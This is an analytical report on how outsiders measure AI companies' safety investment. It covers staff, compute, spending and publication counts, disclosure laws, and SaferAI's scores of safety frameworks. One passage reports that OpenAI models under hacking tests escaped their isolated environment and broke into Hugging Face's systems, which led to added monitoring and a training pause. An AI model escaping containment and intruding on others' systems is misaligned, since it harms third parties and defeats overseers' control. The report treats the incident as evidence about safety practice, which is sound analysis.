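# Measuring how much AI companies invest in safety

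## What counts as investing in safety, and what outsiders can see

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. All three do some work to keep their models from causing harm and describe that work publicly, but no leading company publishes audited figures for what it costs. Outsiders therefore have to judge how much a company invests in safety by using a proxy, which is something measurable that stands in for what they cannot observe. Proxies include the number of safety researchers on staff and the quality of a published safety policy.

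Outsiders can also see less than they could in 2024. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Some of the largest gaps in disclosure concern compute, the computing power that companies use to train, run and study their models.

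### Four meanings of safety effort

"Safety effort" can mean at least four things. Resources are the money, staff and compute a company puts in. Activities are what people do with those resources, such as testing a model before release or studying why it misbehaves. Commitments are promises about future conduct, usually in a published policy. Results are the harms that the company's work prevents.

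Different measures of safety investment can rank the same companies differently, and each ranking can be correct for what it measures. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each employ 1,000 technical staff. Alder has 150 people working on safety but has published no safety policy. Birch has 20, and has published a long, careful policy on when it would delay a model. Alder ranks well ahead on safety staff, while Birch ranks ahead on published policies. If most of Alder's 150 do research that may become useful in ten years, and Birch's 20 test every model before it goes on sale, Birch also leads on pre-release testing. If Alder serves 100 million people and Birch serves a few hundred banks, Alder will probably also have more reported accidents, whatever the quality of its safety work.

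A company's safety work can be stronger in one area than in another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades companies, gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI that could escape human control.

Results matter most and are the hardest of the four to measure. Prevented harms can't be observed, so measuring them requires an estimate of what would have happened without the safety work. Counts of harms that did occur are a poor substitute. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Human editors review each case, and Stanford HAI warns that coverage leans towards English-language media and conspicuous events. An automated monitor at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic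 organisation, picked up 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the database recorded in all of 2025. Counts evidently depend heavily on the method used, and a rising count may reflect wider use of AI as much as weaker safety work.

Commitments are much easier to observe because companies publish them, but they are only promises. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match those companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for safety practice.

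### What work counts as safety work

Even a company willing to publish its safety budget would have to decide what to count. Alignment research is meant to make models pursue the aims their developers intend. Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse such requests and filtering what users type and what the model answers. Content moderation deals with more everyday abuse, such as harassment. Security staff prevent theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Policy staff write the company's internal rules and deal with governments.

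Published definitions of safety work vary widely in scope. Stanford HAI tracks "responsible AI", which has fourteen dimensions, including safety, privacy, fairness and environmental sustainability. "Technical AI safety research" is a narrower term for research meant to prevent large-scale harm from misuse of AI or from AI acting against its developers' intentions. It excludes most content moderation and policy work, and probably most ordinary security work. A company could truthfully report a large or a small safety budget depending on which definition it chose.

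A second problem is that some safety work also improves the product, which would make investment hard to measure even if everyone agreed on a definition. Training a model to follow instructions is one example. After its first stage of training, a model continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. Developers then train it further, using examples of good answers or people's choices between pairs of answers. This makes the model more likely to do what its user intends, which is a goal of alignment research, and also makes it a product that people will pay for.

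When work serves both safety and commercial goals, accountants call its cost a joint cost, and there is no single correct way to divide it. A company might have 1,000 technical staff, of whom 50 study alignment or test for dangerous capabilities and another 100 train models to follow instructions. Its safety share is 5% if it excludes the second group, 15% if it includes them, and 10% if it counts half of them. Security spending is also hard to divide, because stolen model weights would endanger the public and hurt the company commercially.

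Other safety measures make the product worse, at least for some users. Stanford HAI cites recent studies in which improving safety reduced accuracy. A filter that blocks dangerous questions about viruses may also block a legitimate biologist's questions, and a company that delays a launch for further testing gives up revenue. These losses may be the clearest evidence that a company is willing to sacrifice other goals for safety, since no commercial motive explains them, but they would not appear in a safety headcount or research budget.

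### Safety frameworks

Most of what companies do publish consists of safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify, assess and limit severe risks from their models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, first proposed the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The first such policy appeared in September 2023.

In a typical framework, the company names a capability that would make a model dangerous and tests its models for it, often during training as well as before release. If a model comes close to that threshold, the company tightens security around the weights and adds safeguards against misuse. If the safeguards fall short, it holds the model back. One threshold in the version of Anthropic's policy that METR examined was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical,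 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The steps vary by company. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison, nine set capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, archived by AGORA). Four more joined later. By December 2025, METR's list of published frameworks covered ten of the original sixteen; IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai were missing. The signatories also promised to assign "sufficient resources" to the work, but the text includes no figure or method for calculating one.

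A company can change its safety framework quickly without changing its budget or staffing. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

### What the law makes companies disclose

Frameworks were voluntary at first, but California has since made them compulsory for the largest developers. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies most strictly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, cybersecurity and internal governance. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within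 30 days, with a justification. With each new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

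None of these duties covers spending or staff numbers. A company may also redact trade secrets, which could well include a detailed budget if its framework contained one. The statute forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. That rule could plausibly apply to an inflated claim about safety staffing, but it gives companies no reason to make such claims at all.

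California also does not require independent checks of the disclosures. An earlier version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not. As of November 2026, developers still wrote most of the required disclosures themselves, and later state laws on AI auditing left audits optional for them, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). New York and Illinois have followed California with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

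The European rules come closer to addressing resources. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers them one voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, xAI has signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and enforcement is planned from August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

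The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the code, requires a signatory's management to oversee whether the people responsible for severe risks have appropriate staff, money and compute. The company must provide these resources but doesn't have to publish them. For each model, it must also send the EU's AI Office a report that includes a description of the access and other resources its evaluation teams received. Those teams should have adequate staffing and compute budgets, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove sensitive commercial information.

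Neither the California statute nor the European code requires a company to publish how much it spends on safety or how many people it employs to work on it. A European regulator may learn something about the resources behind particular evaluations. That information is useful, but it covers much less than the company's total investment in safety.

### Who makes the measures, and why

Universities and non-profit organisations produce most of the existing measures, and individual researchers have added counts of staff and papers. One aim is to put reputational pressure on companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues published an early comparison through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, and hoped it would encourage a "race to the top". The Future of Life Institute grades companies and lists changes each could make, with fairly modest effort, to raise its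 score.

Another aim is to help governments. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the purpose of SB 53 as generating evidence for later policy, with public bodies checking companies' claims. Independent scores could help with that checking. Investors and job-seekers could use them too, although Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues mentioned neither group as an audience.

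The main efforts and their dates are these:

- October 2023: Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues score six companies' safety policies against 42 practices recommended by the UK government.
- 2023 to 2025: the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on disclosure in three successive years.
- August 2024: METR compares the first safety frameworks, and by December 2025 its comparison covers twelve.
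- November 2024: the Future of Life Institute publishes its first AI Safety Index, on six companies. Further editions follow in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026, the last covering nine.
- 2025: SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, scores twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria.

In the Leverhulme exercise, 15 researchers compared the policies of six companies with 42 practices published by the UK government. The government published the practices on 27 October 2023, shortly before it hosted an international summit on AI safety, and the companies released their policies the same day at its request. The researchers gave a company 2 points for each practice its policy met, 1 point if it "maybe" met the practice and 0 if it failed, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked every score. Anthropic came first with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75% each, OpenAI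 with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues summarised this as no company meeting more than 82% of best practices, which is slightly loose because a "maybe" earned half marks. A company rated "maybe" on every practice would have scored 50%, ahead of Meta. The scores also depended on how companies wrote their answers. Anthropic lost points on the handling of training data partly because it seems to have thought the government was asking only about data from users. The group called its work a rapid review and invited criticism.

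The item most relevant to investment was conducting research to advance AI safety, and all six companies received credit for it. The reviewers suspected that the government had worded this practice too vaguely. A company with three safety researchers could meet it as fully as one with three hundred.

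## Counts of safety staff, computing power, money and papers

The most direct proxies for safety investment are counts of people, computing power, money and published research. Most of these counts are informative only as a share of a total, and outsiders usually have to estimate the count, the total or both.

### Staff

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column, gives what Olson calls a rough estimate of safety staffing at the leading AI companies. According to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

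Mentat says her counting method is undisclosed and the term "safety role" is undefined, so the total may include content moderators and policy staff. The companies also vary widely around the average, from two or three people at xAI to roughly 200 at OpenAI. If both figures are part of the 373, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. The xAI figure is plausible, since the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there in 2026.

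An independent tally of AI safety organisations, published in September 2025, gave much smaller numbers, with 15 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where one FTE is one person working full time) at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. These figures cover only technical AI safety research, and the compiler tried to exclude teams that don't do it full time. He estimated most organisations' numbers from their websites, and those of the large companies partly from their research agendas and publications. A separate list added 10 FTEs each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind for policy and governance.

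OpenAI has about 15, 25 or 200 safety staff, depending on the count. The two sources are only six months apart, so hiring can hardly explain the thirteenfold gap. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of safety work.

Errors in the tally may also explain some of the gap. The tally listed the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, at 10 FTEs, but a member of the group replied that the number was closer to 18. The tally is unlikely to be more accurate for a company that publishes no staff list. It also counts only full-time teams, so it misses people who work on safety part of the time. A hundred engineers who each spend one day a week on safety amount to 20 FTEs, which is more than the tally's total for OpenAI's technical staff.

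The safety share also depends on the denominator. "All employees" includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so the share falls when a company builds a sales force, even if its research doesn't change. Suppose that 4,400 of the 11,000 employees are research staff. Dividing each of the two counts by all employees and by research staff then gives four different shares.

| Safety staff counted | Share of 11,000 employees | Share of 4,400 research staff (assumed) |
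|---|---|---|
| 373 (Olson) | 3.4% | 8.5% |
| 85 (2025 tally, with no figure for xAI) | 0.8% | 1.9% |

The highest share is about eleven times the lowest. The 8.5% is too high if some of Olson's 373 people work in policy or moderation, because they would be in the numerator but not the denominator. The 1.9% is the best constructed of the four shares for measuring how companies divide their research effort, because it compares researchers with researchers. But its denominator is invented and its numerator is probably too low.

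The share of staff who work on safety can also mislead over time. Mentat notes that, three days after Olson's column, OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its headcount within the year. If its safety team stayed the same size, the share would fall by almost half with no loss of safety work. The share would fall even if the team grew by half, although the company would be doing more safety work.

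The companies could settle much of this themselves by reporting their own counts. The Future of Life Institute's survey for its AI Safety Index includes a question about how many full-time-equivalent staff work on technical safety. In 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai answered "10+", while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams without giving numbers. Deciding whom to include is hard, but these three companies could presumably report how many people are on the teams they named.

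Former employees sometimes provide numbers that companies don't. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, had left, reducing their number from about 30 to about 16. This is one person's estimate, and it doesn't show how many replacements OpenAI later hired. The remaining 16 is close to the 15 in the following year's tally, which suggests that both counts used a similarly narrow definition.

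Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI does more of the research. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks largely by themselves, for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, so a small safety team with many agents may get a lot done. But if most of the agents work for other teams, the safety share of staff will overstate the safety share of research. Which case applies depends on how the company allocates its compute.

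### Computing power

Most of the money also goes to compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute to develop models and $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers. Compute made up 70% of the total, and staff and everything else made up the rest. These figures are somewhat speculative because they come from press reports. Epoch's figures for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, come from the companies' stock market listing documents. Staff accounted for 23% of spending at Z.ai in the first half of 2025 and 15% at MiniMax in the first three quarters. A count of safety staff therefore leaves out the largest part of these companies' budgets.

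In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and publicly pledged it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it close to 20%. Leike's statement supports the claim that the team had trouble getting compute, but the claim that it never got close to 20% depends on the unnamed sources.

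Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the safety team's share of compute would have fallen below 20% as the company's total grew, because "secured to date" tied the amount to what the company had in mid-2023. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the first year and triples its total every year, to 300, 900 and then 2,700. If the safety team gets one fifth of the first year's total, or 20 units, in every year, its share is 20% in the first year, 6.7% in the second, 2.2% in the third and 0.7% in the fourth. Over the four years it uses 80 of 4,000 units, or 2%. A promise of 20% of each year's compute would have given it 800 units, ten times as much.

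Faster growth makes the share even smaller. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If a company's total compute grew at that rate, the same 20 units would be 0.3% of the total in the fourth year and 0.9% over all four years.

The pledge could also mean 20 units in total, spread over four years, which would be 0.5% of the 4,000. The word "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the starting amount larger. A pledge that outsiders could check would need to state the total, the period and what counts as safety use.

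Outsiders can sometimes estimate a company's total computing power. For example, OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Outsiders can't estimate the share used for safety in this way, because safety experiments run on the same kinds of chips in the same data centres as the company's other work.

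In August 2026, OpenAI gave a figure for the cost of monitoring its models, which appears to be the closest a leading company has come to disclosing safety's share of compute. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out the company's response, which included closer monitoring of models during training and testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI says it won't pass this on to customers.

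*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese news report, states more precisely that OpenAI estimated the overhead at about 20% of the inference compute under monitoring, with large differences between tasks. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations when either involves tool use by OpenAI's more capable models. It is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity.

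This 20% is a share of the compute used for the monitored inference, so it has a different denominator from the 20% in the 2023 pledge. Monitoring adds 2% to a company's total compute if the monitored inference makes up 10% of that total, and 8% if it makes up 40%. Without knowing that proportion, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much monitoring adds to its total compute. The figure also excludes alignment research and the compute used to run the evaluations.

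OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The delay may have cost the company more than the monitoring did, but it could have had causes other than safety. Liu quotes online commenters who wondered whether AI companies might start to cite safety when a training run has gone badly, and outsiders would struggle to tell which was the real reason.

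A few weeks later, as Constantin reported, OpenAI published how its allocation of chips between classes of model had changed during August. The breakdown doesn't separate safety work from other work. It does suggest that OpenAI tracks its chips closely enough to publish a safety share, although the company would have to decide how to classify training that serves both safety and commercial goals.

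### Money

The sums that companies disclose are mostly grants to outside researchers. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In December 2023 it announced a $10 million grant programme connected with its Superalignment work. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors started an AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million.

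These are small amounts for companies of this size. Liu cites press reports, based on information from investors, that OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That implies costs of about $19 billion for the quarter, of which the $7.5 million grant is 0.04%.

The 0.04% covers only a grant to outsiders, so it excludes what OpenAI spends on its own safety staff and compute. If we assume that the roughly 200 safety staff in Mentat's account each cost $1 million a year in pay and overheads, they would cost $200 million a year, about 27 times the grant, before counting any compute.

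A company's grants to outside safety researchers don't reliably rise and fall with its internal safety budget. It might fund university researchers because it has cut its own team, or give no grants because it has hired the researchers it would have funded. The Future of Life Institute therefore uses one indicator for a company's own technical safety research and another for its support of outside research. Companies also have more reason to announce grants than other safety spending, because grants bring good publicity without revealing internal priorities.

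Company accounts are a more promising source because publicly traded companies must publish detailed finances, though these don't usually list safety spending separately. US rules require a total for research and development, which would normally include safety research without itemizing it. Epoch AI's breakdown of the three companies' spending has categories for compute, staff and other costs, but none for safety.

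Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. This legal duty sets no minimum for safety spending. Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), lists ten main points, which include $131 billion on hand and compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, but no figure for safety.

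Mowshowitz also thinks that the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If so, the reason may be that the filing is addressed to investors. A company has reason to make its safety spending look small to investors and large to legislators and the safety researchers it wants to recruit. Adjusting a spending figure to suit the audience would be much harder if auditors had checked it against a fixed definition.

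### Papers

Published research is the easiest of these proxies to count, because anyone can check the list of papers. The Future of Life Institute counted technical safety publications from 2023 to May 2026 for the nine companies in its Index. Anthropic had 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba 4. xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral had none.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI rank in the same order here as in the 2025 tally of FTEs. This agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent sources would be, because the compiler of the tally based his estimates for large companies partly on what they had published. A company with no qualifying publications may still do safety work. Z.ai, for example, had none but reported more than ten technical safety staff.

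A raw count of safety publications favours companies that publish a lot overall. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried to correct for this by estimating safety's share of each company's output. It covered 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publications index, which begins in 2023. Google's language model Gemini Flash 3 estimated from each title the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a trend for each company.

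Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. It fell steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. The author was surprised and suggested that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams have begun to publish more. The data don't show whether this or a real shift in priorities explains the fall.

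The method limits what can be concluded from these trends. Titles give little information for classifying research, especially when it serves both safety and capabilities. Rounding makes this worse, because a title with a 55% probability of being about safety is counted fully as safety research, while one with 45% isn't counted at all. The samples are also small. OpenAI's has 59 posts, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post in an average year would change that year's safety share by about 17 percentage points.

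The analysis also counts different things for different companies. A post on a company's front page is a selected announcement, while an entry in a publications index may be one of dozens of routine papers. The author considers this the analysis's biggest fault and thinks Google DeepMind's share probably reflects how its researchers spend their time better than the other two companies' shares do. Counting preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication, would make the comparison fairer.

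Safety's share of a company's publications can overstate its share of the company's research. Companies have a commercial reason to keep capabilities research secret, because a new training method would help their competitors. Publishing safety research usually does them less commercial harm and improves their reputation. Suppose a company completes 200 research projects, of which 20 concern safety. If it publishes all 20 of these and only 20 of the other 180, safety makes up half of its publications but a tenth of its research.

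Secrecy can also create a false trend. If the same company publishes only 10 of its capabilities projects the next year, safety's share of its published work rises from 50% to 67%, although its research hasn't changed. Growing secrecy could partly explain OpenAI's rising share. It doesn't explain Anthropic's falling share, which would mean that the company had become more open about its other work or had shifted its effort away from safety.

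Companies may hold back safety research as well. According to the fi-le.net analysis, safety researchers at Google DeepMind said they had more difficulty than others in getting resources or permission to publish. This comes from an unstated number of personal contacts. If they are right, Google DeepMind's count of 40 understates its safety research by an unknown amount. A count of papers also gives a month's work by two people the same weight as a year's work by thirty.

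## Scoring companies' published safety policies: the SaferAI ratings

AI companies' safety frameworks describe what they will do if one of their models turns out to be dangerous, which counts of staff, chips and papers don't show. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has scored twelve of these frameworks criterion by criterion. They come from the companies that kept their promise at the Seoul summit to publish one. SaferAI released its first scores in July 2025, which Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), and published a full study in December 2025, revised in March 2026.

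### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI adapted its 65 criteria from risk management in older high-risk industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. It groups them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds known and unknown risks and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and how it turns that limit into thresholds it can test for.
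- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, measures against loss of control, and checks that all of these keep working.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge or audit them, and what the company discloses.

A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement and 25% for limited detail. It gets 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps, 90% for comprehensive detail, and 100% for the highest possible standard. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than an optional one ("we may consider"). One researcher did the initial scoring for three dimensions and another did it for governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency between companies.

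One criterion is whether a company defines its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept, at least in words and for every type of risk it covers. Meta scored 75% because it lists the outcomes it must prevent, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50%. It set a limit of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage for misuse, but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining that phrase.

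This criterion carries about 2.3% of the total weight, so Meta's score of 75% on it adds about 1.75 percentage points to its overall score. Google DeepMind could gain about 1.5 points by writing an equally clear definition.

### The scores

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
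| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
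| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

The median is 18%, and no company reaches 50% in any dimension. Because the dimensions have equal weight, the overall score is a simple average. Google DeepMind's four scores add up to 82, which gives 20.5%, and SaferAI reports 20%. (Elsewhere in the study its governance score is 11%, which gives 20.25%.)

Differences of a point or two mean very little. Before rounding, Meta leads Google DeepMind by less than one point, and the study contains inconsistencies large enough to affect a gap that small. For example, it gives G42, an Emirati technology company, three different scores for internal audit (10%, 25% and 50%). Using the highest instead of the lowest would raise G42's total by about one point. Errors of this size are far too small to explain the gap between the top two companies and the median.

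SaferAI also calculates a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted, for each criterion, the best provision found in any of the twelve frameworks. Suppose there were only two criteria, weighted equally. If one company scored 80% and 0% and another scored 0% and 60%, their totals would be 40% and 30%, but the peer ceiling would be 70%.

A framework that combined the best provisions of the twelve real ones would score 54%, three times their median. This is the average of its scores on the four dimensions, which are 47%, 39%, 54% and 75%. SaferAI's conclusion gives the figure as 51% and its detailed table as 52%. The table is too low because, for risk analysis and evaluation, it uses the best score of any single company (30%) instead of the score for the combined provisions (39%).

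The peer ceiling distinguishes between two explanations for low scores. In governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%, so good provisions exist but most companies haven't adopted them. Banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors, which an AI company could copy. In risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is only 39%, and SaferAI suggests that the methods companies would need for this work may not exist yet.

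The ceiling reflects what companies have been willing to write, which may be more than they could carry out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A company with less capable models can promise to halt development at a dangerous threshold that it is unlikely to reach.

### What the frameworks leave out

No company states its risk tolerance as a combination of the severity and likelihood of harm. OpenAI comes fairly close on severity. It counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Without that probability, outsiders can't tell whether a decision to release a model was consistent with the company's policy. Companies may have a reasonable excuse, since the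 *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds that the field lacks clear methods for setting acceptable levels of risk and linking them to what models can do.

The thresholds for safeguards are just as vague. For instance, a company could promise that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick its model into giving dangerous help will succeed. No framework contains such a number, and no company scores above 10% on this criterion.

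Unknown risks get even less attention. Nine of the twelve companies score 0% on committing to look for types of risk they haven't already listed, and the other three score no more than 10%. OpenAI's first framework included a programme for finding new categories of risk, but the company later removed it. Measures against loss of control are also weak, with a median score of 6%.

Independent oversight is also rare. Anthropic is the only company with a clearly designated executive for risk, and only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, describe a strong role for a board committee. All twelve companies score 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write about their models.

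Several companies also judge their risk against that of their competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and the Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored allowed weaker safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them. The argument for such clauses is that a careful company gains little by holding back a capability already available elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But if every company measures itself against the others, they can all lower their standards once one of them does.

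### Comparing scores over time

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, used a five-point scale and covered everything a company had published, including research papers and the reports released with new models. Since 2025 SaferAI has scored only companies' safety frameworks. It gives three reasons: a framework is a continuing commitment while a paper may describe a single experiment, the earlier method favored companies that publish a lot, and model reports vary in depth even within one company.

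These are good reasons, but the change makes the 2024 scores useless as a baseline. In 2022 Anthropic published research on open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a model to discover problems nobody specified in advance. Anthropic could get credit for that paper under the 2024 method, but under the current one it scores 0% for identifying unknown risks because its framework doesn't commit to such testing. A company's rating could therefore fall between 2024 and 2025 without any change in its behaviour.

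Comparisons between scores since July 2025 are more reliable because SaferAI has promised to keep the current method fixed. xAI's score fell from 18% that month to 16% in the later study. In between, it published a new version of its framework that replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's score stayed at 20%, although it also made its commitments vaguer in September 2025. Its earlier version defined one threshold as roughly doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024, while the new version refers only to a substantial acceleration over historical rates. Neither company explained its changes clearly, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies had learned something or wanted more freedom.

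The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, after SaferAI had finished scoring. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the new version dropped the company's pledge to pause unilaterally, which dated from the original policy. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic published a long explanation of its reasons.

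SaferAI's weights give a rough idea of how much this change might lower Anthropic's score. The criterion on halting development counts for 3.25% of the total score, and Anthropic scored 50% on it. If that fell to 0% and nothing else changed, Anthropic would lose about 1.6 points and drop just below OpenAI. The new policy also has sections on risk reports and external review, which could raise its score on other criteria. Anthropic has kept revising the document, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, so the 34% score applies to a policy the company no longer follows.

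### How far to trust the scores

The most serious objection is that SaferAI gives companies credit for promises whether or not they keep them. SaferAI accepts this and cites xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (the usual report on a model's tests and limits) although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI says outside audits and legal penalties have to make companies keep their promises. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies that spend billions a year.

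A specific promise can also be a bad one. A company can earn a high score for defining a capability threshold, even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. It can also commit to an annual audit and then hire an incompetent auditor. SaferAI concedes that it can't detect either problem without access to internal documents and test data.

The ratings can also understate a company's safety work, because a company may do more than it writes down. In 2025 Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils in its framework with the phrase "appropriate governance function", and SaferAI lowered the company's score. The councils may have kept meeting as before. SaferAI replies that its criteria cover things companies ought to document publicly, so a vague framework deserves a low score even if the practice behind it is sound. This defence is convincing if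 the scores are meant to measure accountability, but much less so if they are used to estimate how much safety work a company does.

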